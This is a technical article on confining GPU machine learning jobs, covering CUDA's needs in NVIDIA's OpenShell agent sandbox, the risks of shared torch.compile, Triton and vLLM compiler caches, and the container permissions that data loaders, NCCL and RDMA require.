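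Landlock cannot grant access to only the thread-name files (the comm file of any thread in any process), because each of its rules covers a specific file or everything under a specific directory. AppArmor, an older Linux access control, can do this because it matches paths against patterns. But an administrator has to load AppArmor's rules into the host's kernel, while any program can apply Landlock to itself, which is convenient for a sandbox that has to run on many machines.

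NVIDIA could also keep /proc read-only by changing its library to ignore a failed attempt to name a thread, or to have each thread name itself. It is unusually well placed to do this because it makes both the library and the sandbox, OpenShell. Changing the sandbox was still quicker, since OpenShell also has to work with drivers people have already installed.

Every sandbox that requests a GPU gets the wider access, and more sandboxes request a GPU than run CUDA. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NemoClaw, a product that sets up agents in OpenShell, version 0.0.39 creates sandboxes with GPU access by default whenever the machine has an NVIDIA GPU. With a version of OpenShell that includes the merged change, even an agent that only edits text would get a writable /proc on such a machine. The operator can prevent this by switching off GPU access for the sandbox.

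### NVIDIA's claim that GPU access relaxes nothing

On 11 June 2026, eight days after the merge, NVIDIA updated *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026), a page for prospective users where it states that requesting a GPU "does not modify or relax any aspect of the declared policy". It had made much the same claim on 20 March in *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026).

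Much of this is accurate, since Landlock, the system-call filter, the network rules and the unprivileged user all stay active in a GPU sandbox. But the merged change does modify the declared policy by moving /proc from one list to the other.

The June page may have described an older version of OpenShell, since merged code reaches users only with the next release. But its claim that operators can use the GPU normally under an unchanged policy is false for both versions when the policy lists /proc as read-only. Before NVIDIA's repair, OpenShell left such a policy unchanged and CUDA failed. After the repair, CUDA can start, but OpenShell has changed the policy.

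GPU access can also lead an operator to leave off a protection they would otherwise turn on. When OpenShell runs sandboxes on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, it can put them in a user namespace. Root in the container is then an unprivileged user on the host, so a program that escapes has less power there. The feature is off by default. NVIDIA recommends it for clusters without GPUs. It has not verified that its GPU plugin for Kubernetes works with the feature, so it advises testing first on clusters with GPUs.

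### The disputed need for memfd_create

After the /proc problem was found, an OpenShell user reported error 304 again and blamed a different restriction, the block on memfd_create. This system call makes a file that exists only in memory and has no path. Landlock's file rules depend on a file's location, so they are a poor fit for a program that runs from such a file. *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026) added memfd_create to the list of refused calls on 2 April. Eleven days later, *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp denylist, SSRF protection, and inference policy enforcement* (johntmyers, 2026) extended the filter to sandboxes with open network access, which had previously skipped it.

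The user was running NVIDIA's Omniverse ray-tracing software on an RTX 5080. The monitoring tool and the graphics interface Vulkan both worked in the sandbox, but CUDA did not. The software ran when the user started it in the same container outside OpenShell's restrictions. Switching off Landlock did not help. In a direct test, memfd_create failed inside the sandbox and succeeded outside it, so the user concluded that CUDA needs the call.

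The tests show that OpenShell blocks memfd_create and that something other than Landlock stops this software. Starting the software outside the sandbox lifts all the restrictions at once, so the tests do not show whether CUDA's own use of memfd_create causes the failure. The usual way to find out would be to trace the program's system calls, but OpenShell blocks the call that tracing relies on.

There is also evidence against the user's conclusion. elezar's basic CUDA test passed in an OpenShell sandbox on 28 May, which suggests that not every CUDA program needs memfd_create to start. johntmyers had blocked the call almost two months earlier, and NVIDIA's June documentation still listed it as one that OpenShell always refuses.

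Both observations can be correct, because the two tests used different software and possibly different driver versions. The ray-tracing software combines CUDA with graphics, and there is some evidence that NVIDIA's graphics code uses in-memory files. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, confines its GPU process with a seccomp filter, with an exception that lets NVIDIA's driver "seal" a file so that nobody can change its size. Programs mostly use seals on in-memory files, so the ray-tracing software plausibly needs memfd_create even though a basic CUDA program does not.

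Running both programs with the same driver, allowing memfd_create but keeping every other restriction, would probably settle the question. OpenShell had reached version 0.1.7 by 3 November 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, so an operator should check the current rules before relying on those from June.

If CUDA programs need the call, OpenShell would not have to allow every use of it. Since version 6.3, Linux has had a flag that creates an in-memory file that cannot be executed, and the user proposed allowing only calls that set this flag. Seccomp can check for the flag because it is passed directly in the call's arguments. But a filter cannot add the flag, so the proposal works only if NVIDIA's library already sets it. Linux also has a setting that makes in-memory files non-executable by default. With that setting on, the filter would only have to block calls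 that explicitly request an executable file.

### Telling a real need from an accident

Error 304 reveals little about what CUDA needs. CUDA also fails with this error in a lightweight sandbox from the company Union that relies on an unprivileged user namespace. According to *GPU*, a guide to Union's sandboxes, CUDA works in another type, built with the tool bubblewrap, which runs the program "in a posture the NVIDIA driver accepts". That description doesn't identify which part of the first sandbox's setup causes the error.

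Without an explanation, Union's customers who want to use bubblewrap inside a job's own container have to give that container the very broad capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN and run it without AppArmor's restrictions. The container then has more privilege than before, even if the sandbox inside it is restrictive. Union recommends a separate container for production GPU work, partly because that keeps the job away from the calling program's credentials.

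GPU computing can work inside a user namespace. *Spur* (Tyagi, Sun et al., 2026) presents AMD's open-source job scheduler, whose own container system uses user namespaces to run jobs without root and passes AMD's GPU device files into the container. The example given is a PyTorch training job on four GPUs. This is a product announcement rather than a security test, and AMD's driver is different from NVIDIA's. But NVIDIA's container tools also support rootless Docker and Podman, which both rely on user namespaces. CUDA therefore probably fails in Union's lightweight sandbox because of some narrower detail of that sandbox.

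Docker provides a similar counterexample for system calls. Its default filter refuses every call that is not on its list, which is closer to least privilege than OpenShell's approach of allowing every call that is not explicitly forbidden. In elezar's control test, the same CUDA program passed in a plain Docker container, so CUDA can start under a filter that denies by default. Docker's list has to suit containers of every kind, though, so it is much longer than any one program needs. A basic CUDA test cannot show how short the list could be for a particular training job.

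How a seccomp filter refuses a call affects how easily anyone can tell that the filter caused the failure. The bug report *[CRASH] OpenGL acceleration except gtk* describes a crash in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. When a user switched on QEMU's own seccomp filter together with NVIDIA's graphics libraries, it crashed at startup with the message "Bad system call". A crash is worse for the user than an error code, but this message makes the filter easy to identify as the cause. OpenShell returns a permission error instead, which the calling library may report as something vaguer. Seccomp can also log a call and let it through. An operator could use that mode on a test machine without confidential data to see which calls a job makes before deciding what to refuse.

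Even a complete log of what CUDA does would not establish what it needs. The log would include the writes to the thread-name files, for instance, which don't affect the arithmetic. NVIDIA's library required a writable /proc as of 2026, but NVIDIA could remove that requirement, unlike the one for access to the device files. The need for memfd_create is unproven for CUDA in general, and OpenShell's developers had good reason not to allow the call based on one report.

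Some of the excess access comes from defaults. When OpenShell's developers wrote their GPU roadmap, a plain request for a GPU under Docker or Podman still gave the sandbox every GPU in the machine. They planned to change the default to one GPU, which would not affect most jobs that need only one.

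## Code compiled at run time and the caches that store it

Once CUDA has started, many machine learning jobs generate new machine code, write it to disk and load it. Administrators often configure servers to prevent this, because an attacker who breaks into a program may try the same thing.

### Why the code does not exist in advance

NVIDIA's GPU generations use different machine code. A library can include machine code for the GPUs its developers know about, along with PTX, a portable low-level language that NVIDIA's driver can translate for other GPUs. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?*, the driver first looks for machine code that fits the GPU, then for PTX to translate, and returns an error if it finds neither.

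The other reason is speed. If two successive steps of a model run as separate GPU programs, the first writes its results to GPU memory and the second reads them back. Combining the steps into one program avoids this, but the best combination depends on the model's operations and matrix sizes, and nobody can compile every combination in advance. Developers therefore use Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU programs in a form of Python, or torch.compile, a PyTorch function that generates the code for them.

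Web browsers also compile code at run time when they run JavaScript, but PyTorch and Triton are harder to confine because they start ordinary compilers as separate programs and load the files those compilers write.

Red Hat's *What GPU kernels mean for your distributed inference* (2026) describes precompiled GPU programs that sit in the container image beside PyTorch, where image scanners and a cluster's admission rules apply to them. Code that a job compiles at run time does not exist until after those checks.

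### One torch.compile call, from first run to second

Ulgen, in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, uses a small example function that takes the sine of every number in one matrix and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With both matrices on an NVIDIA GPU, the first call in PyTorch 2.6 goes roughly like this:

1. TorchDynamo, the front end of PyTorch's compiler, reads the function's Python bytecode and records the operations as a graph. For training, a second component adds the operations that compute gradients.
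2. TorchInductor, the back end, computes a key from the graph, the inputs, the settings, the GPU and PyTorch's own source code. It looks for that key in the fxgraph folder of its cache and finds nothing.
3. TorchInductor writes Triton code for the sine, and a Python file that runs the GPU programs in the right order. It normally leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS.
4. Triton translates its code into PTX and starts NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, which turns the PTX into a file of GPU machine code called a cubin. Triton also uses a C compiler such as gcc to build small libraries for the processor, which load the cubin and launch it.
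5. TorchInductor may time several versions of a GPU program and record which was fastest.
6. The job imports the Python file, loads the small libraries and passes the cubin to the driver. TorchInductor saves a description of the compiled graph in the fxgraph folder.

If part of the function runs on the CPU, TorchInductor also generates C++ code and starts a C++ compiler, which produces another shared library. NVIDIA's cache is not used in the example because Triton gives the driver finished machine code.

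On the second run, a new process traces the function again and computes the same key. According to the PyTorch source code, TorchInductor then loads the files stored under that key one by one and checks whether each suits the current input sizes. When one does, TorchInductor restores any Triton files it needs and loads the generated Python file, without having to start a compiler.

The second run therefore loads four kinds of file that can contain code: the saved graph, the Python file, the shared libraries and the cubin. PyTorch saves the graph as a pickle, Python's format for storing objects, and loading a pickle can run code contained in it.

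### Default locations and size limits

| Cache | Default location on Linux | Variable that moves it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA's translated PTX | ~/.nv/ComputeCache | CUDA_CACHE_PATH |
| Triton on its own | ~/.triton/cache | TRITON_CACHE_DIR |
| PyTorch's compiler, including Triton's files | /tmp/torchinductor_ followed by the username | TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR |
| vLLM, including PyTorch's and Triton's files | ~/.cache/vllm | VLLM_CACHE_ROOT |

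vLLM is a widely used program for serving language models. It moves Triton's files into its own folder only while its compile caching is on, which is the default. If an operator switches that caching off, Triton goes back to the folder in the home directory, and the operator has to protect that one instead.

CUDA's cache on desktops and servers is limited to 1 GiB by default and 4 GiB at most, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*, and the driver removes older entries to make room. Ulgen and Larsen list no such limit for PyTorch in *Compile Time Caching Configuration*. In the PyTorch forum thread *What is accumulating in /tmp/torchinductor_{USER}/triton?*, a user whose training run had crashed with a full disk reported hundreds of gigabytes in that folder. An operator who gives a job a writable cache should also set a disk quota for it.

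### Hardening rules that compilation breaks

An operator can make a container's whole file system read-only so that an intruder cannot leave anything behind. CUDA still works under this restriction because it can translate PTX without saving the result. But Triton's loading code takes file names, so a newly compiled GPU program has to be in a file before Triton can use it. Operators usually keep the image read-only and add one writable folder for the cache.

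**Non-executable temporary directories.** Linux can mount a directory with the noexec option, which stops programs from running files there or loading them as shared libraries. PyTorch's default cache is in /tmp, which is often mounted this way. Splunk's *Error if the /tmp Directory is Missing the Execute Permission* describes how an unrelated product's installer fails under this option with the message "failed to map segment from shared object". It suggests moving the files or removing the option.

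For a GPU job, noexec blocks only one of the four kinds of file. Python reads its source files and pickles as data, and a cubin runs on the GPU rather than the CPU. The option can therefore break a job while still allowing most of the ways to load new code.

**Images without compilers.** Many operators remove compilers from production images so that an intruder cannot build tools there. In *Build VLLM without installing gcc?*, a user reported that vLLM would not start properly in a minimal Red Hat container without gcc. Installing gcc also installed Linux kernel headers, which the user said introduced many vulnerabilities. Headers are source text and contain no running kernel, so many of those vulnerabilities probably did not apply to the container, but reports of them still make it harder for an image to pass a company's security review.

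vLLM's official image includes development tools. An automated answer in the forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?* gives the reason as run-time compilation by torch.compile, Triton and a third library, FlashInfer. It calls precompiling for every possible hardware configuration impractical. That is true for a public image that has to work everywhere, but a company with one type of GPU and one model has far fewer configurations to cover.

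The general rule behind noexec is that no location should be both writable and executable. A job that compiles shared libraries needs at least one exception to this rule. Keeping the files in memory would avoid the disk, but that requires memfd_create, which OpenShell blocks.

These rules help most with a program whose code never changes, such as a web server. A training job already runs whatever Python its user wrote, and an intruder who controls that Python can do most of what a compiler would allow. If the outer confinement works no matter what code the job runs, giving the job a private folder for compiled code adds little risk. The risk grows when a second job loads files from that folder.

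### When one job loads another's cache

Anyone who can write to a shared compiler cache may be able to choose code that other jobs run, with those jobs' access to data and credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to minimize shared mechanisms of this kind.

Sharing is common because it saves time. The documentation for SGLang, another program that serves language models, suggests copying one cache to every machine that will run the model (*Enabling cache for torch.compile*). fal's *Optimize startup with compiled caches* describes how one worker on that GPU cloud can compile a model and save the result for the others to load. PyTorch keeps a separate cache for each username by default, but users can point several accounts at one folder or share entries through a Redis database. According to Ulgen and Larsen, PyTorch copies an entry it finds in Redis to the local disk and uses that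 copy in later runs. Deleting a bad entry from the database would therefore not remove it from machines that had already fetched it.

The cache keys do not protect against a malicious entry. PyTorch checks that an entry matches the PyTorch version, the Triton version and the GPU, which prevents accidental mismatches. But the key identifies the compilation requested and does not show who produced the stored result.

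vLLM's developers are the most explicit about this. vLLM's *Security* page warns that vLLM treats its cache folders as private and trusted and loads their contents without a cryptographic check. It adds that someone else who can write there may be able to crash vLLM or run arbitrary code in it. The developers advise operators to let only the account that runs vLLM read and write the folders, and to copy caches only from a trusted build process.

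For Triton, Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) also finds no check beyond matching the signature and arguments. Its warning is milder, calling the potential for outright exploitation unclear and expecting denial of service, corruption and other failures. But that warning is about GPU programs, while vLLM's folders also hold formats that can run code on the CPU. Operators who use PyTorch or vLLM should therefore plan for the more serious risk of code execution.

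PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy that came with version 2.6, tells users that "models are programs" and that they should run untrusted ones in a sandbox, but it does not mention compiler caches. PyTorch's *torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts*, the reference page for the function that loads a saved cache, does not warn about untrusted files either. Yet the policy forbids PyTorch's developers from using shared caches when they build releases. They accept much slower builds because somebody could tamper with the cached files.

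Two published flaws affect PyTorch's file loaders. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) records a deserialization flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0's loader for .pt2 files, which can hold models compiled in advance. The flaw has low severity and requires local access, and the entry lists no response from the project. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* describes memory corruption in the restricted loader for model checkpoints, which could let a malicious file run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes it. PyTorch's developers built that loader to be safer than ordinary pickle loading, which the compiler cache used in version 2.6.

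Neither flaw is in a compiler cache, but that is weak evidence that shared caches are safe. vLLM's documentation already states that anyone who can write to the cache may be able to run code, so its developers might well treat a report of this as a configuration mistake rather than a flaw.

### What a cold start costs

The simplest remedy is to give every job its own empty cache, but each job then spends time recompiling its code. In the measurements below, a start is warm if it reuses a cache and cold otherwise.

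thomasjpfan (2025), in *Keep Warm with Portable torch.compile Caches*, timed the first compiled call of ResNet152, an image recognition model, at 21.1 seconds cold and 8.9 seconds warm. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) reports that vLLM took 112 seconds to start Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a machine with two AMD GPUs, and just over 62 seconds with a cache. For a much larger model, Llama-3 70B split across several GPUs, a user in the PyTorch forum thread *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile* reported more than 15 minutes of compilation at each start.

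The saving from Triton's cache alone is less certain. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) puts it at about 30% of start-up time, but the graph for its attention benchmark shows 10 seconds without the cache and 3 seconds with it, a saving of 70%.

These delays hardly matter for long training runs, since 15 minutes is about 0.15% of a week. They matter much more for a service that starts extra copies of a model when traffic rises, because users wait while each new copy compiles the same code. They also add up for a researcher who restarts a job twenty times a day. The researcher can keep a private cache between runs, which is safe as long as all the runs are allowed to access the same data.

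### Remedies that keep the speed

Compiling ahead of time can remove the compiler from the job. For ordinary CUDA code, developers include machine code for every GPU they intend to use. They can check for missing machine code by setting CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT to 1, which makes any GPU program without suitable machine code fail to load.

PyTorch can also compile a whole model in advance, but loading the result may still unpack a shared library into /tmp, so the operator may not be able to mount /tmp with noexec. Red Hat prefers caches because a model compiled for the wrong hardware fails, while a job with a missing cache can compile what it needs. That failure is useful for enforcing least privilege because it shows that the job needs something nobody has approved. Compiling in advance suits a fixed model in production much better than research code that changes every day.

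**Prebuilt read-only caches** keep most of the speed without letting jobs write to a shared folder. Red Hat's experimental tool Model Cache Vault packs a cache into a container image, which a trusted build process can sign and each machine can verify before use. The tool compares the image's labels with the machine's GPU and rejects a cache made for another vendor's hardware. McFall (2026), a Red Hat engineer, planned to show at that year's PyTorch Conference Europe how the same approach works across a cluster, with each machine mounting signed caches.

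The signature protects only the image, so the operator also needs to mount the unpacked files read-only to keep a job from changing them. A small change to the model or a library's version can produce a new key that the prebuilt cache does not contain. The job then needs a compiler and a private writable folder, or it has to stop.

**Signing individual entries** catches changes made after the build. Red Hat's extension for Triton checks each GPU program's files before Triton loads them. In a test with a deliberately damaged file, it stopped the run. It works less well for most machine learning jobs, because PyTorch and vLLM later load Triton's compiled files through their own code, which bypasses the check. The extension also does not cover the small libraries that Triton builds for the CPU.

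The extension cannot sign code as Triton compiles it, because the cache records file locations that change when the signed copy moves. Signing at that point would add little protection anyway, because the job would hold the signing key and an intruder in the job could use it to sign malicious code.

**Disabling the cache** stops a job from loading old entries, but the job still has to compile code. CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE stops the driver from saving translated PTX, so the driver may have to translate it at every run. TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES turns off TorchInductor's caching, and TRITON_ALWAYS_COMPILE makes Triton ignore what it has stored. PyTorch and Triton still write new code to files and load it, so the job still needs a compiler and a writable folder. If the operator instead gives each job a new private folder and deletes it when the job ends, the job has the same protection from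 other jobs' code, and its own processes can reuse what they have compiled.

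## Shared memory, locked memory and communication between GPUs

Containers isolate one program's processes from another's, but a training job consists of many processes that have to exchange a lot of data quickly. Some prepare the data, others each run one GPU, and a large job repeats this setup on several machines. Docker's defaults are too strict for much of this traffic, so vendors' instructions add flags that loosen them.

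Some of these flags raise a limit, so the job can use more of a resource it already has, such as memory. A badly behaved job can then slow down its neighbors but still can't read their data. Other flags remove a barrier between the job and the host. Both kinds often appear in the same command, and people copy the whole command.

### How much shared memory a data loader needs

A GPU often handles images faster than one process can read and decode them, so PyTorch's DataLoader can start worker processes that prepare batches ahead of time. The workers pass these batches to the main process through /dev/shm, a directory whose files exist only in memory. As a user explains in the PyTorch forum thread *Could not unlink the shared memory file, potential race with systemd*, the loader creates a file there and immediately deletes its name, but keeps the file open so the processes can still use it.

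Docker limits a container's /dev/shm to 64 MB by default, according to the blog Mikihands. The loader in Khanna and Singh's *Data Loading Optimization in PyTorch* needs more than this. It has four workers and uses batches of 32 images, each 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels and four bytes per value. Each worker prepares two batches ahead, the default in PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025).

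- One image takes 3 × 224 × 224 × 4 = 602,112 bytes.
- One batch takes 32 times as much, about 18.4 MiB.
- Four workers with two batches each can have eight batches waiting, which take 147 MiB.

Docker's default shared memory limit has room for only three of the eight batches. When space runs out, the worker may die with a "bus error", which a beginner is unlikely to trace to a size limit. The main process may also still hold the batch it is training on, so 256 MB would be a reasonable setting for this loader. The total rises to 1,176 MiB with batches of 256 images, or with eight such loaders, one per GPU, in the same container.

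A researcher who can't change the container can have the program use fewer workers, use smaller batches or prepare only one batch ahead, as Khanna and Singh suggest. Preparing only one batch ahead isn't enough here, because four batches still take 73.5 MiB. Sending the images as one-byte values and converting them on the GPU would cut the total to about 37 MiB, which fits. Khanna and Singh also suggest having PyTorch share files by name instead of as open files. This helps a job that has reached its limit on open files, but it doesn't reduce the space the batches take up in /dev/shm.

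Loading data without workers avoids the problem but is slow. In Khanna and Singh's benchmark, four workers made training about 2.7 times faster. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Docker with no ipc=host but multiple workers* reported that training took 10 times longer without workers. Many jobs therefore need more than 64 MB of shared memory.

### A private /dev/shm or the host's

Docker has two flags that solve this. The --shm-size flag gives the container a larger /dev/shm of its own. The --ipc=host flag puts the container in the host's IPC (inter-process communication) namespace, so it uses the host's /dev/shm and shares it with every other container run with that flag.

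File ownership still gives some protection in the host's /dev/shm. But many containers run as root, which in an ordinary Docker installation is the same user as root on the host. Root can open any file in that directory that has not been unlinked, so a job with this access could read or alter data that other jobs are passing between their processes.

NVIDIA and PyTorch both present the two flags as equal alternatives, NVIDIA in its instructions for running PyTorch containers and PyTorch in instructions quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Shm error in docker*. The user who asked for help in that thread could not use --ipc=host because their company forbids it for security reasons.

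A data loader gains nothing from sharing the host's IPC namespace, because its workers and main process all run in one container. The `--ipc=host` flag is popular because the host's /dev/shm is usually half the size of main memory, so nobody has to work out how much a job needs. But a private /dev/shm can be just as large. Its configured size is only an upper limit, and files use memory only as the job writes them. An operator can set 16 GB for every job and rely on the container's memory limit to stop a job that uses too much.

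The host's /dev/shm can also be less reliable than a container's private one. NVIDIA's *Runtime and MPI issues* warns that systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, may delete a user's shared-memory files if it treats the user as logged out. Jobs started by a cluster's scheduler can crash this way, because their user may appear to be logged out while they run. NVIDIA's fix is to turn off the cleanup for the whole machine. A container with a private /dev/shm doesn't need this change, since the host's systemd cleans up only the host's directory.

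Kubernetes has no direct equivalent of --shm-size. Operators mount a volume at /dev/shm instead, as a reply in the fast.ai forum thread *RuntimeError* explains. Kubernetes can keep such a volume in main memory and limit its size. It also has a setting that corresponds to --ipc=host, but a data loader doesn't need it.

### Locked memory

An operating system normally moves pages of memory and writes some of them to disk when memory is short. A GPU copying data by DMA can't follow these moves, so the program first locks, or pins, the pages in place. Linux limits how much memory an ordinary program may lock because the kernel can't reclaim locked pages when another program needs memory.

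Docker's `--ulimit memlock=-1` removes the limit on locked memory for one container. NVIDIA recommends this setting, along with 1 GB of shared memory, for containers that use NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs. For errors on InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters, NVIDIA suggests removing the limit for every user on the machine, but the container setting is enough for a containerized job. If the operator also limits the container's total memory, the job can't lock more than that amount.

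Pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit, have no setting for the limit on locked memory, so they usually get the capability IPC_LOCK instead. In an example pod for InfiniBand, Microsoft Azure notes that this capability removes the limit, which would otherwise be 64 kilobytes. IPC_LOCK permits little besides locking memory and using large pages, so it is far narrower than capabilities such as SYS_ADMIN.

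Pinning doesn't always make a job much faster. In Khanna and Singh's benchmark, it raised the total speedup only from about 2.7 to 2.8, because preparing the images took most of the time. Pinning matters more for jobs that constantly move data to and from the GPU. Network cards that write directly into a program's memory also generally depend on it.

### AMD's misleading out-of-memory error

On AMD GPUs, locking memory can fail for a reason unrelated to any memory limit. *AMD pods don't properly support GPU memory allocation*, by ktabrizi, describes a program that failed with an "out of memory" error when it tried to allocate pinned memory on AMD machines from RunPod, a company that rents out GPUs. ktabrizi then tried a short test program on other AMD hardware. It worked directly on the machine but failed in a Docker container that had the GPU's device files. It worked again when ktabrizi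 switched off Docker's seccomp filter, as AMD's instructions advised.

The tests show that the filter was refusing something, but not which system call. The calls that control NUMA are one candidate. On a server with several processors, each processor has some memory close to it, and these calls let a program choose which memory to use. Docker blocks them by default, according to NVIDIA. AMD's *Run ROCm Docker containers* (2026) recommends switching seccomp off for programs that use numactl, a tool for making the same choice. (ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA.)

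If blocked NUMA calls are the cause, the container needs only a filter that allows those calls too. Adding the capability SYS_NICE would also work, since Docker's default filter then permits them, but it would also let the program change other processes' priorities. This explanation doesn't account for the unusual permissions ktabrizi saw on the device files, which returned to normal without the filter. Seccomp cannot change a file's permissions, so the filter may also have been blocking a call that the listing tool made. Running the test program with only the NUMA calls added to the filter would show whether they are the cause.

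RunPod replied that it had mostly run language models and had not had similar problems. ktabrizi suggested a slightly more permissive filter. RunPod answered that if dropping the filter was the only solution, it would do so when it started running containers inside small virtual machines. That order is sensible because the job would then no longer share the host's kernel.

### Sharing GPU buffers on one machine

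When several GPUs train one model, each usually works on different data, and the job has to combine their results after every step. NCCL does this on NVIDIA hardware. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, NCCL lets one GPU access another's memory directly where possible, normally over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs) and otherwise over PCIe (the general-purpose connection inside a server).

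If each GPU has its own process, the processes have to share buffers. One asks the driver for a handle to its buffer and passes it to another, which asks the driver to map the same GPU memory. (These requests use ioctl commands that single-GPU programs may never send.) NVIDIA's *NVLink and Docker/Kubernetes* states that processes in containers must share an IPC namespace for NVLink to work correctly, and gives three ways to arrange it:

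- Run all the processes in one container that has all the GPUs.
- Use separate containers, and let one container's private namespace be shared with the others by name.
- Use the host's namespace, which NVIDIA does not recommend on machines with several tenants.

The first option is simplest and suits most training jobs, because their processes all belong to one user and run the same code. The second helps if parts of a job need different software. In Kubernetes, containers in the same pod already share an IPC namespace, so an operator can put them in one pod. Either way, the processes get the sharing they need without using the host's IPC namespace.

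Losing the direct path can slow training substantially. Suppose eight H100 GPUs train a model with 7 billion parameters and must combine results that take two bytes per parameter, or 14 GB. In the usual ring method, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount, or 24.5 GB. An H100 can send up to 450 GB per second over NVLink, so this takes at least 0.05 seconds. Over PCIe, at about 63 GB per second, it takes at least 0.39 seconds. If the rest of the step takes one second and nothing overlaps, the slower path makes each step about a third longer. Real programs avoid part of this delay by communicating while they compute. An operator can measure the difference by setting NCCL_P2P_DISABLE to 1, which turns off direct transfers, as NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* explains.

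Without the direct path, NCCL can pass data between the GPUs through main memory, traditionally by creating files in /dev/shm. In NVIDIA's example of a failure, NCCL was trying to create a file of about 4 MiB. Docker's default /dev/shm has room for 15 files of that size, and the data loader uses the same space.

Since version 2.24, with recent drivers, NCCL by default allocates this memory through CUDA instead, which requires working NUMA calls. At first, NCCL could therefore fail in an ordinary Docker container unless the operator added SYS_NICE or set a variable to restore the old method. From version 2.26.5 on, NCCL checks whether the new method works and falls back to /dev/shm if it doesn't, so SYS_NICE is no longer required. NVIDIA still recommends making the NUMA calls available because the new method is more reliable when a job aborts its communication.

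### RDMA between machines

Jobs that span several machines often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which each machine's network card reads and writes a program's memory directly. If the card can reach GPU memory, the data don't have to pass through main memory. Like a GPU, the card has a device file, and after setup the program gives it work without a system call for each message.

To use RDMA, a container needs the network card's device file, a network interface connected to the card, and permission to lock memory. NVIDIA's *Deploy MacVLAN Network with RDMA Shared Device* provides these through an RDMA device, a second network and the IPC_LOCK capability. NVIDIA's *Host Device Network with RDMA* gives the pod a whole network card and again adds only IPC_LOCK.

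NVIDIA's *Deploy SR-IOV Network with RDMA* also adds IPC_LOCK, but it makes the container privileged as well. A privileged container has every capability and can open all the host's devices, and Docker and Kubernetes switch off its seccomp filter. SR-IOV makes one physical card appear as several, so that each container can have its own. It doesn't seem to require a privileged container, since Microsoft Azure's example also uses an SR-IOV plugin and adds only IPC_LOCK. NVIDIA's example may be privileged for another reason, because it runs a large image with many network tools, but anyone setting up a training job should test whether the job needs the setting before copying it. Likewise, Red Hat's *Using DPDK and RDMA* runs its example container as root and adds IPC_LOCK, although the capability, rather than the root user, lifts the limit on locked memory.

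Containers are also commonly given host networking, which exposes all the host's network interfaces and so lets the job reach services intended only for the host itself. This became common partly because Docker's default network uses addresses that only the local machine can reach, while NCCL's processes have to contact each other before they can start. Kubernetes, however, normally gives every pod an address that other machines can reach, and a second network like the one in NVIDIA's examples connects the pod to the fast card. Google Cloud's *Collect and understand NCCL/gIB logs for troubleshooting* also requires this kind of multi-network setup for Google's version of NCCL's networking. Host networking is thus mostly a way to avoid configuring the network, and a job on a single machine has even less use for it.

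If RDMA isn't available, NCCL can use ordinary TCP connections, but large training runs need RDMA. The slowdown from using TCP depends on the hardware. Azure's example pod requests eight InfiniBand cards, which at 400 gigabits per second each could send 14 GB in 0.035 seconds at best. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet connection would take at least 1.1 seconds, and the processor would have to do more of the work.

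In some of NVIDIA's newer systems, NVLink also connects GPUs in different machines. NCCL then needs write access to the device file for an IMEX channel. The channel controls which processes may share memory between machines. NVIDIA says that NCCL may report "operation not permitted" without this access, and suggests changing the files' permissions. An operator can limit the access by giving each job a single channel that no other job has.

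| NCCL's path | What the container needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly between GPUs on one machine | One container, or a shared IPC namespace | Data go through main memory |
| Main memory through /dev/shm | A large enough private /dev/shm | NCCL fails to start |
| Main memory allocated through CUDA | NUMA calls, for example through SYS_NICE | NCCL returns to /dev/shm |
| TCP between machines | An address the other machines can reach | The machines cannot form one job |
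| RDMA between machines | The card's device file, its network interface and locked memory | NCCL uses TCP or stops with an error |
| NVLink between machines | Write access to one IMEX channel | NCCL may fail with a permission error |

None of these paths inherently needs a privileged container or the host's IPC namespace. Host networking can be the only practical choice where nobody has set up a second network. Even with the right permissions, a container can be slow if the InfiniBand network is misconfigured.

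### What AMD recommends now

As of late 2026, AMD still recommends turning off seccomp for PyTorch. In AMD's *Install PyTorch for ROCm*, the command for ROCm 10.2 and PyTorch 2.15 starts a container with host networking, the host's IPC namespace, the capability SYS_PTRACE and no seccomp filter. The command is the same for every user, including someone who wants to run a small model on one GPU.

AMD's other instructions grant less access. Its July 2026 Docker instructions require only the GPU's device files and describe switching off seccomp as optional. AMD's *Runtime and MPI issues* recommends 1 GB of shared memory and unlimited locked memory, as NVIDIA does for NCCL. AMD's *Running Workloads* uses AMD's container toolkit. Its Docker examples add no other permissions, but they run only the monitoring tool rocm-smi, so they don't show that a training job would work, just as running nvidia-smi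 did not show that CUDA worked in OpenShell.

The broadest command is in AMD's *Running ROCm Docker containers* (June 2026). It starts a privileged container, then adds SYS_PTRACE and the GPU's device files, which a privileged container already has. It sets shared memory to 128 GB and uses the host's IPC namespace. The size setting is redundant because a container in the host's namespace has no /dev/shm of its own. The command also gives the container access to the user's home directory, where people often keep passwords and login keys. The redundant flags suggest that someone collected them over time and never worked out what the job needs.

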